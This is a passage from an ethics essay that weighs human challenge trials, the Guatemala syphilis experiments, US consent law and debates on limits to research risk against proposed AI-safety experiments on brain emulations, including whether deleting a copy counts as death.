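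The trials came closest to overriding participants' wishes with the quarantine, which they could not simply leave once infected. But they had agreed to this beforehand, and the purpose was to protect other people. The equivalent for an emulation would be a rule that a copy which might damage other computer systems has to stay on an isolated machine. Such a rule could justify containing the copy against its will, but not experimenting on it.

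Lockdowns are a better precedent than the trials for overriding consent, because they restricted people who objected. But a lockdown spread its burden over a whole population, gave each member some protection in return, and did not use anyone's body to produce knowledge. Military conscription is closer to the proposed experiments, since it exposes particular unwilling people to a serious risk of death for the sake of others. Some philosophers have asked whether research could ever work the same way.

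### Is there a duty to take part in research?

*Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty* (Harris, 2005) gives two arguments for a duty to contribute to research. The first is that people should prevent serious harm when they reasonably can, and medical research prevents a great deal of it. The second is that almost everyone has benefited from vaccines, antibiotics and other results of past research, so it is unfair to accept these benefits and refuse to contribute.

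Harris compared research with jury service. British citizens between 18 and 70 can be called to serve for ten days or more, and a court can fine those who don't appear. He reasoned that if the state may compel people to keep the justice system running, it may in principle compel them to take part in research, which saves more lives. He did not recommend compulsion, which he thought should be a last resort for when voluntary means had failed or the need was "urgent and of overwhelming importance".

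Although that last phrase seems to leave room for an appeal to an AI catastrophe, Harris's own examples are giving a blood sample and letting researchers keep tissue that a surgeon has already removed. When the risks to subjects were significant and the benefits to others equally large, he thought conscription "would almost certainly not be appropriate", because it would be unfair to force any particular person to bear such a burden. He had already assumed a large benefit, so pointing to one does not change his answer. He was stricter still about people who cannot decide for themselves. He thought researchers should use them only when no competent person could take their place, and should never force someone who resists.

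Since Harris accepted that military conscription can be justified, a critic could ask why research should be different. A lottery might answer his worry about fairness. Suppose a country has ten million young adults and chooses 100 of them by lot for an experiment that kills one participant in ten. Before the draw, each person's risk of dying in the experiment is:

(100 ÷ 10,000,000) × 0.1 = 0.000001, or one in a million

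If the experiment reduced everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by more than one in a million, each of the ten million would be safer with the lottery and so would have a selfish reason to support it in advance.

This is a serious argument for a draft, but it fails for emulations. A copy that researchers made for the experiment would be certain to be chosen, and the people whose risk went down would have had no chance of being chosen. Harris's complaint about singling someone out would apply in full.

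Schaefer, Emanuel and Wertheimer, in *The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research* (2009), defended the duty on different grounds. They rejected the argument from helping others as too demanding, because it would oblige people to take part even at a significant risk of harm if the expected benefit to society was large enough. Using the scale of an AI catastrophe to justify harming emulations relies on the same reasoning, so two of the best-known defences of a duty to take part in research offer little support for it.

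Schaefer and colleagues argue that medical knowledge is a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone from it. Such goods tend to be undersupplied because people can benefit without contributing, so they think everyone ought to do a fair share. In their example, a doctor invites John, a patient with a chronic condition, to join a trial that involves extra blood tests and scans. They think John should agree unless he has a good reason not to, such as a sincere religious belief about his body or an excessive burden. The duty may be weaker when the risks are significant, and it holds only if the burden of taking part is smaller than John's overall benefit from medical research.

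They also required consent and the right to withdraw without penalty. If Robert has often lent Samantha his tools, she may owe him the loan of hers, but he may not take them without asking. Schaefer and colleagues did accept that society may override a person's control of his body in extraordinary circumstances, such as when it makes a vaccine compulsory, and said only that the need for medical research "today" was not such a circumstance. An AI catastrophe might be one. But a compulsory vaccine is very safe and usually protects the person who receives it, and neither would be true of a harmful experiment on an emulation.

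One objection to a duty to take part in research was that people already contribute through taxes and insurance. Chan and Harris (2008), in *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, replied that beachgoers who have paid for a lifeguard must still help a drowning swimmer if the lifeguard has wandered off. But they limited the duty to what is reasonable given the balance of burden and benefit. *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty*, a reply to Harris, accepts that research is an important social good but argues that people may choose when and how to fulfil their duty to take part, as they do with charity. On that view, nobody could demand that someone take part in a particular experiment.

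An emulation's duty to take part in research would probably be weaker than a person's. It would remember being vaccinated but would no longer have a body for medicine to protect. It might benefit from a study that averted a catastrophe, if that catastrophe would have destroyed it too. Even then it would owe only a fair share, and a team that put the same copy through hundreds of experiments would soon demand more of it than any human has ever owed.

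### What the law requires when people cannot consent

Doctors still need to study diseases of infants and treatments for unconscious patients. US law starts from a general ban. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (2011), no investigator may involve a person in research without the informed consent of that person or a legal representative, apart from a few exceptions. For children and emergency patients, the law replaces the subject's own consent with other protections:

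| Subject | Risk allowed | Benefit to the subject | In place of the subject's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, ordinary low-risk study | No more than minimal, roughly that of a routine check-up | None required | The child's agreement and a parent's permission |
| Child who may benefit | More than minimal, if the benefit justifies it | Required | The child's agreement and a parent's permission |
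| Child who will not benefit | A minor increase over minimal | None, but the study must concern the child's own condition | The child's agreement and normally both parents' permission |
| Patient in a life-threatening emergency | Reasonable given the patient's condition | Required | Efforts to reach the family, public consultation and independent monitoring |

The third row is the closest to a challenge trial, because the subject takes a risk purely for others. *§ 46.406 Research involving greater than minimal risk*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires the knowledge to be of "vital importance" for understanding or treating the child's disorder or condition. The procedure must also resemble what the child would normally go through in medical care, school or social life. For example, a child with leukaemia might give an extra sample during a test she was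 already having. Infecting healthy children with the coronavirus in 2020 would very probably have failed these conditions, however many lives it might have saved.

A study's importance can raise the permitted risk in one way. According to HHS, the US health department, a review board may refer a study that fails the usual tests to the health secretary if the study offers a reasonable opportunity to understand, prevent or relieve a serious problem affecting children. This is the closest these rules come to an exception for high stakes, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) still requires both parents' permission, unless one parent is dead, unavailable or has no legal responsibility for the child. Review boards can waive parental permission where it would not protect the child, for instance in research on neglected or abused children. This exception is meant to protect the child and does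 not depend on the value of the research.

The emergency rule does allow researchers to treat people without anyone's consent. The US Food and Drug Administration adopted it in 1996 and called it a "narrow exception" in FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996). Consider a trial of a new drug for people whose hearts have stopped. The patient cannot speak, and the drug will work only if doctors give it within minutes. eCFR's *§ 50.24 Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* requires a review board to establish, among other things, that:

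- the patients' lives are in danger and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory;
- the patients cannot consent, and doctors must act before they can reach a legal representative;
- researchers had no reasonable way to identify the patients in advance;
- the treatment may directly benefit the patients themselves, on the evidence of animal and other earlier studies;
- the researchers could not practicably do the study with consent.

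The researchers must try to reach the patient's representative while the treatment can still work. If they cannot find one, they must try to ask a family member whether he or she objects. Before the study starts, they must consult the communities the patients will come from and publish their plans, and they must later publish the results. An independent committee monitors the data. The researchers must tell patients who recover, as soon as possible, that they were in a study and can leave it.

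"Emergency" has a much narrower meaning here than in arguments about the pandemic. It means a danger to the patient, and the experiment has to be an attempt to save that patient. Doctors would not have been allowed to infect an unconscious man to test a vaccine, even though the pandemic threatened millions of other people.

A rule modelled on this one would permit some research on emulations. If a copy started up in obvious distress, could not answer questions, and did not respond to any known repair, researchers could try an experimental one, provided that somebody independent of the laboratory could object on the copy's behalf. The rule would exclude experiments on that copy for the sake of AI safety, because they would not be meant to help it. It would also exclude any experiment without consent on a copy that could talk, since the team could ask for consent. The team could not claim that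 it had no way to identify its subjects in advance, because it would have chosen whose brain to scan.

Researchers might also want to mislead a healthy copy, such as by staging a false escape to see how it behaves. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*, a guide to research rules, notes that the main US regulations on research allow a waiver of consent only when the risk is minimal. A brief, harmless trick might meet that standard, but convincing a frightened copy that it was free and then recapturing it would not.

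### The Guatemala experiments

In 1946 a US Public Health Service team led by the physician John Cutler began exposing people in Guatemala to syphilis, gonorrhoea and chancroid, a bacterial infection that causes genital ulcers. The subjects were prisoners, soldiers, patients in a state psychiatric hospital and sex workers. The work ended in 1948 and remained almost unknown until the historian Susan Reverby found Cutler's papers in a university archive in 2003 and presented them in 2010. President Obama apologised to Guatemala that October and ordered an inquiry.

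The nine-month inquiry covered more than 125,000 pages of records. It found that the researchers had intentionally exposed 1,308 people, according to *Presidential Commission found gross violations in Guatemalan studies* (2015). University of Virginia (2011), where one of the commission's members taught, reported that the researchers infected people by inoculation or through contact with prostitutes, and that fewer than 700 subjects received any treatment. By 1953, 83 subjects had died, although WYSO (2011), a US radio station, reported that the commission could not tell whether the infections had killed them. The researchers also tested blood from children in schools and an orphanage, without infecting them. *Victims Again*, an account of the later litigation, reports that the team took samples from more than 5,000 people without proper consent.

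*"Ethically Impossible": STD Research in Guatemala from 1946 to 1948* (Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, 2011) found "gross violations of ethics", judged both by modern standards and by the researchers' own understanding of the rules of their time. The researchers therefore can't be excused on the grounds that nobody in the 1940s knew better. In 1943 Cutler and his colleagues had carried out a similar study on prisoners in Indiana, in which they told the men about the risks and infected only volunteers. Three years later they did not give the Guatemalans the same choice.

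The Pan American Sanitary Bureau, whose successor now distributes WHO's criteria for deliberate infection, sponsored the work with a US government grant. Amy Gutmann, who chaired the commission, said in a summary of *"Ethically Impossible"* that the people who approved, conducted and funded the experiments were "morally culpable to various degrees". Victims and their families later sought damages from Johns Hopkins University, the Rockefeller Foundation and the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb. The case had 842 plaintiffs by the time it reached the Fourth Circuit as *In re Estate of Alvarez v. Rockefeller Foundation* (2024). According to *Victims Again*, the federal appeals court dismissed the case nine years after it began.

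Someone who favours experiments on unwilling emulations could fairly object that the Guatemala experiments were wrong in many ways. The researchers deceived people, left many of them untreated, chose subjects who could not protect themselves and never published the results. A careful experiment without consent might avoid all of these wrongs, so the case does not prove that lack of consent alone would be enough to condemn it.

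But syphilis was a major cause of illness and death in the 1940s, and research on preventing it could have had great social value. If the team had designed its study well, treated everyone promptly with penicillin and published everything, the study would have been much less cruel. The researchers would still have infected psychiatric patients and prisoners who had never agreed to it, and few people would say the seriousness of the disease made that acceptable. The Indiana study is an imperfect comparison because prisoners may find it hard to refuse, which is why 1Day Sooner's letter excluded them from COVID-19 trials. Even so, it shows that the researchers could have asked for consent.

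Guatemala is also a closer match than London for an experiment on an unwilling emulation because its subjects had less control over their own lives. Most of the people Cutler's team infected lived under the control of an institution, such as a prison, an army or a hospital, whose officials could give the researchers access to them. A laboratory that ran an emulation on its own computers would have more control over its subject than any of those officials had.

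## Would the precedent cover experiments that destroy the subject?

Some experiments on emulations would destroy the subject. A team might alter a copy's mind step by step until it broke down, to learn which parts keep a person honest. Another team might make a copy power-seeking, study it, and then delete it because they thought it too dangerous to keep. If the copy understands all this and consents, the question is whether there is an upper limit on risk that applies whatever the study's benefits.

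### The Nuremberg clause on death

The best-known limit is Article 5 of the Nuremberg Code, which critics cited against the COVID-19 trials. It rules out any experiment that researchers have reason to expect, before they start, will kill or disable someone. The one exception, which the judges qualified with "perhaps", is for experiments in which the doctors running the study are subjects too.

*Limits to research risks* (Miller and Joffe, 2009) traces the exception to Walter Reed, a US Army doctor who studied yellow fever in Cuba around 1900. The disease killed 10 to 60 percent of those who caught it, and doctors had no real treatment. Reed's team exposed volunteers to mosquitoes suspected of carrying the disease and injected others with patients' blood, knowing that somebody might die. Several of the 33 volunteers fell ill, and one investigator who had experimented on himself died.

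*Self-censorship*, a paper on publishing self-experiments, describes a less flattering explanation from the legal scholar George Annas. He argues that the Nuremberg prosecutors needed a case against the Nazi doctors that nobody could turn against the US government, whose army had knowingly risked subjects' lives. Annas rejects the exception for investigators who are also subjects. So does *The Nuremberg Code*, a critique of the wording, which argues that an investigator's willingness to risk his own life gives him no right to endanger anyone else's, just as being on the plane gives a drunk pilot no right to carry passengers.

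Miller and Joffe point out that Article 5 does not specify how likely death must be, or whether a more valuable study may be more dangerous. This vagueness matters for a challenge trial, because a team that expects 0.03 deaths has little reason to believe that a death will occur, but a team that expects three certainly does. It matters much less for an experiment that ends by deleting the emulation. If deletion is death, the researchers know in advance that a death will occur because they plan to cause it.

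The exception is hard to apply to emulations. A scientist who scanned her own brain and experimented on the copy could not claim it, because she would not share the copy's danger. A copy of a scientist might be able to claim it if the copy experimented on itself.

### Is there any upper limit?

Most research regulations set no maximum risk for consenting adults. The US rules require researchers to minimise risks and keep them reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. Some international guidance goes further. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) reports that an international council of medical organisations held in 2016 that some risks are unjustifiable, however valuable the study or willing the adults. WHO wrote in 2021 that researchers should not run studies that pose serious or irreversible harm. Neither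 statement gives a probability. The bioethicist David Resnik proposes a limit of a 1 percent chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues find his derivation opaque, though they note that the figure roughly matches an American's lifetime odds of dying in a car crash, about one in 95.

Chappell rejects any absolute limit on risk in *'Risky Research' Redux* but still requires both informed consent and a benefit that outweighs the risk. *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models* describes two simpler views, that consent alone is enough and that a large enough benefit alone is enough, and reports that neither has wide support.

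Eyal (2020) also argues, in *Is There an Ethical Upper Limit on Risks to Study Participants?*, that there is no limit. He imagines a challenge trial with a far deadlier virus, in which volunteers would be in extreme danger whether they received the vaccine or the placebo. As Quigley (2024) summarises the argument in *Why Restrict Medical Effective Altruism?*, few moral philosophers accept rules without exceptions, and a very dangerous trial could conceivably be extraordinarily valuable in an emergency, so a limit without exceptions must be wrong.

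In the same year, Eyal and colleagues asked whether their COVID-19 proposal stayed below "a postulated cap" on risk. They could argue that it did without agreeing that the cap exists, so a supporter of the trials could reject the cap without needing to say so.

Eyal's argument also doesn't show that any real experiment would justify deletion, only that a limit could give way in some imaginable emergency. The same reasoning would apply to the rule against experimenting on people who refuse, and few people think an imaginable exception makes that rule useless.

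Miller and Joffe also reject a fixed limit, but they are much more cautious about particular studies. They imagine researchers who want to remove kidneys, or parts of lungs or livers, from healthy volunteers to study how to preserve organs. Surgeons already do these operations for transplants, at a risk of death of about 0.03 to 0.5 percent. Miller and Joffe still doubt that the research would be justified, because a transplant will very probably help a particular patient, whereas nobody knows whether a given laboratory study will ever help anyone. They accept that an emergency may justify considerably higher risks than usual if the results could quickly protect many people.

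Quigley, who had registered with 1Day Sooner, thinks the comparison with organ donors is too cautious. Society lets people enlist in wartime and honours them for the danger they accept, so he sees no reason to stop volunteers from taking similar risks for valuable research. He concludes that there is "essentially no hard cap" on acceptable risk.

Military service is usually much less dangerous than his examples suggest. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues give a rate of 37.6 deaths per 100,000 military personnel per year, or about 0.04 percent, which is close to the early estimate for an infected volunteer. The soldiers who landed in Normandy on D-Day, his most striking example, faced far more danger, but the people who sent them wanted as many as possible to come back. *Towards identifying an upper limit of risk*, which defends a limit, argues that the dangerous activities people compare with research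 usually bring more certain benefits, and that those who do them earn far more public esteem than research volunteers.

### The reasons for having a limit

One reason to limit research risks is that a death can damage public trust in research. Miller and Joffe cite the public reaction to the deaths of Jesse Gelsinger in a gene therapy trial and Ellen Roche in an asthma experiment. Quigley regards the effect on trust as speculative and thinks politicians should decide how much it matters. In *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, Segal and Wendler (2024) support a limit but object that this reason depends on people finding out. By that reasoning, a dangerous trial would be more acceptable if researchers ran it in secret, or while a war distracted the public. A laboratory could delete a copy of an emulation without anyone outside knowing, so concern for public trust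 would protect emulations least in secret experiments, where they would most need protection.

Another reason for a limit is the integrity of doctors. Bull and colleagues report that some ethicists base a limit on the duty of care that researchers owe to participants. Miller and Joffe reply that researchers do not have a doctor's duty to do what is medically best for each person. Transplant surgeons do not have that duty towards donors either, since removing a healthy kidney is bad for the donor. But they still observe a limit, and will not take a healthy donor's heart even if she is willing.

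People also make mistakes about risk, and Segal and Wendler use this fact to make the most developed case for a limit. They argue that a woman's consent can make it permissible for a friend to enter her house, but that consent cannot make slavery permissible or entitle someone to play Russian roulette with a willing person's head. They think people are better off without the power to consent to such things, because it would rarely help anyone, and a person who used it by mistake could lose everything.

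Segal and Wendler's Interest Principle holds that consent cannot make an action permissible if people are better off without the power to consent to actions of that kind. They also give a version based on respect, because treating someone as able to sign away her most basic interests can be disrespectful. Both versions allow substantial risk. Segal and Wendler accept taking a small sample of a volunteer's kidney for research, with a risk of death between one in 8,000 and three in 1,000. They reject a study with a 50 percent risk of death, but don't say where between those figures the limit lies.

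Quigley could reply that adults make irreversible mistakes in many areas of life and that researchers can test how well volunteers understand the danger. This is a good reply for moderate risks, where a mistaken volunteer will probably survive, but much weaker when death is nearly certain. If deletion is certain, the emulation can't misjudge its probability, but it could still be wrong about how much the experiment would achieve, or about whether another copy's survival means that it survives too.

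### A risk of death and a planned death

At the early estimate of a 0.03 percent risk of death, a team that infected 100 volunteers could expect 0.03 deaths. If deleting an emulation counts as a death, a team that deleted 100 emulations would cause 100 deaths. The risk to each emulation would be more than 3,000 times the early estimate for volunteers and 250,000 times the UK study's limit of one in 250,000.

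A hypothetical study with equal numbers can test whether the number is the only difference. Suppose 3,333 emulations volunteer, and a lottery selects one for deletion. Each runs a 0.03 percent risk, and the expected number of deaths is one. Both figures would be the same if researchers infected 3,333 young adults, under the early estimate.

The two studies still differ in what happens to the unlucky subject. If an infected volunteer became seriously ill, doctors would try to save her, and the study would be just as informative if they succeeded. In the lottery, the team would know which emulation was about to die and could save it, but would delete it anyway. The emulation would also have an overwhelming reason to withdraw. The team might never complete the study if it respected every withdrawal, but refusing would break one of the ordinary conditions of research. Rescue therapy, rules for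 stopping early and months of follow-up are all designed for studies in which the researchers want every subject to survive.

Philosophers often distinguish between harm that a person intends and harm that they only foresee. *Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement*, a paper on paid research and dangerous jobs, applies this distinction to socially valuable studies in which researchers foresee risks to their subjects but do not intend them. The UK team's study fits this description well.

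Whether the precedent covers a team that deletes emulations depends on why the team deletes them. If the researchers want to learn how a mind breaks down, they intend the destruction because it produces their result. If they delete a power-hungry copy after the experiment as a precaution, they already have their result and could in principle keep the copy. The ordinary duty to reduce risk would then require them to pause the copy and store it securely on an isolated machine, in case somebody could later repair it. To justify deleting it instead, they would need to show that even the stored copy was too dangerous to keep.

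The objection to planned deletion rests on the size of the risk as well as on the researchers' purpose. A team that infected unvaccinated volunteers with rabies and withheld treatment might sincerely hope that they would live, but that hope would not excuse the experiment, because death would be almost certain.

### Is it death if another copy survives?

So far the comparison has counted each deletion as a death. That may be wrong if the team has a backup or another copy is running on a different machine.

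Some people think little would be lost, because a person is a pattern of memories, character and plans, and survives as long as that pattern continues. On this view, if two copies started from the same state an hour ago and the team deletes one, the loss is an hour of memories. Some sedatives can make patients lose that much, and nobody says the patients have died. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza compare someone who runs a simulated world to a god who can resurrect its inhabitants or return to a "save point", in a passage that Chomanski quotes.

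On the opposing view, two copies are separate subjects as soon as they run separately, however similar they are, because one can be in pain while the other is comfortable. A copy told that it was about to suffer would probably not be relieved to hear that its twin would be fine. Deleting a copy would likewise end that subject's experience, and its twin's survival would be some comfort but would not save it.

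Sandberg's suggestion that an emulation with a backup might suffer only a "partial death" is closer to the first view. If he is right, the loss would depend on the age of the backup. A copy deleted an hour after its backup would lose very little, but one deleted ten years after would lose a decade of friendships and work. A backup that nobody restores would not continue anyone's experience. Because mapping a brain's connections currently destroys the brain, there might be no living original either, so deleting the last copy and its backup would end the person on any of these views.

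Sandberg's principle of analogy is a reason to take deletion seriously, but it cannot show which view of copies is right, because no person or animal has ever had a backup.

Researchers would probably have to act without knowing. Let q be the probability that deleting a copy kills a distinct subject even though another copy survives. The expected number of deaths from deleting 100 copies is:

100 × q

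If q is only 10 percent, the expected number of deaths is 10, over 300 times the figure for the infection study. It falls to 0.03 only if q is 0.03 percent. A team that defended deletion by comparison with the early COVID-19 proposals would therefore have to be at least 99.97 percent sure that the surviving copy keeps deletion from counting as a death. The arguments about personal identity do not support anything close to that confidence.

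### An emulation that agrees to die

In the hardest case, an emulation of a woman who died of cancer has lived for several years with a host that has no connection to the laboratory. It has its own money and adviser, and nobody has altered its motives. It has no backup and believes that deletion would kill it. Researchers who fear an AI catastrophe describe an experiment that would take its mind apart, and it agrees after a month's thought.

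None of the main writers on research risk had this case in mind, but their arguments have fairly clear implications:

- Under Article 5 of the Nuremberg Code, the experiment is forbidden, unless the emulation is one of the researchers and the exception holds.
- Resnik's standard forbids it, because a certain death is 100 times his 1 percent limit.
- Segal and Wendler would very probably say that the emulation's consent cannot make its deletion permissible.
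- Miller and Joffe would not rule it out in advance, but would find it very hard to justify a certain death by such an uncertain benefit.
- Eyal could allow it in an extreme emergency if the experiment were valuable enough.
- Chappell and Quigley could allow it whenever the expected benefit was greater than the loss.

Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues report another argument for allowing such experiments, from Robert Steel, who defended the COVID-19 trials with Eyal. Steel holds that even a study with a terrible balance of risks and benefits can treat its participants acceptably if its aims and the way it selects participants respect their values. An experiment on an emulation that cared above all about preventing a catastrophe might meet that condition better than ordinary trials do for many of the people who join them.

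Allowing the experiment in principle is still a long way from approving it. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues describe a framework for challenge trials that demands much more benefit as the danger rises. For risks above 1 percent, the expected benefit must exceed the expected harm by a factor of:

1,000 × x², where x is the risk to each participant divided by 1 percent

With a 10 percent risk of death, x is 10 and the factor is 100,000. With certain death, x is 100 and the factor is 10 million, so deleting one emulation would need an expected benefit of 10 million lives. The invented probabilities used earlier for an emulation experiment gave only 24,000 lives, about 400 times too few. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the experiment would have to reduce the chance of it by at least one in 800. The framework's makers offered these numbers to start a discussion and may not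 have considered certain death. Still, the calculation shows that even people who reject a fixed limit can reasonably demand an enormous benefit.

Segal and Wendler's argument needs some adjustment for emulations, because they base it on what is good for human beings. They allow that people who are terminally ill and suffering may be able to consent to being killed, but not people who are healthy. An emulation that could otherwise run for thousands of years would have an even stronger interest in being able to end its life. But a power to let a laboratory end its life for the benefit of others is different, and would be dangerous for emulations in general, because laboratories could profit from persuading them to use it.

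The quality of consent also matters more when the result is irreversible. Suppose 95 percent of the subjects who pass a careful consent procedure have given free and informed consent. If a team deletes 100 emulations that pass, about five will have died without truly agreeing. At the same error rate, one or two people in the UK study would have caught COVID-19 without properly understanding what they had joined, but they could have complained afterwards.

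These are good reasons for a general rule against such experiments, even if an emulation like the one in the example would not be wronged. Somebody who gives her life for others may be acting admirably, but it doesn't follow that an institution should ask healthy people to die and then kill them. A defender of deletion could answer that a sufficiently great and certain benefit would outweigh the dangers of a bad rule, and the case for a limit doesn't rule this out.

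The UK study cannot settle the dispute, because its risk of death was so low that both people who believe in a limit on risk and people who reject one could approve it. Other modern challenge trials don't settle it either. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues cite a review of 276 of them, with more than 15,000 participants, that found 24 serious adverse events and no reported deaths.

Reed's yellow fever experiments are a closer precedent for accepting a serious risk of death. One of 33 volunteers died, about 3 percent, which is 100 times the early estimate for COVID-19. Miller and Joffe think a similar risk might be acceptable today in a public health emergency. But Reed's team only needed to see who became infected, so it would have learned just as much if everyone had recovered.
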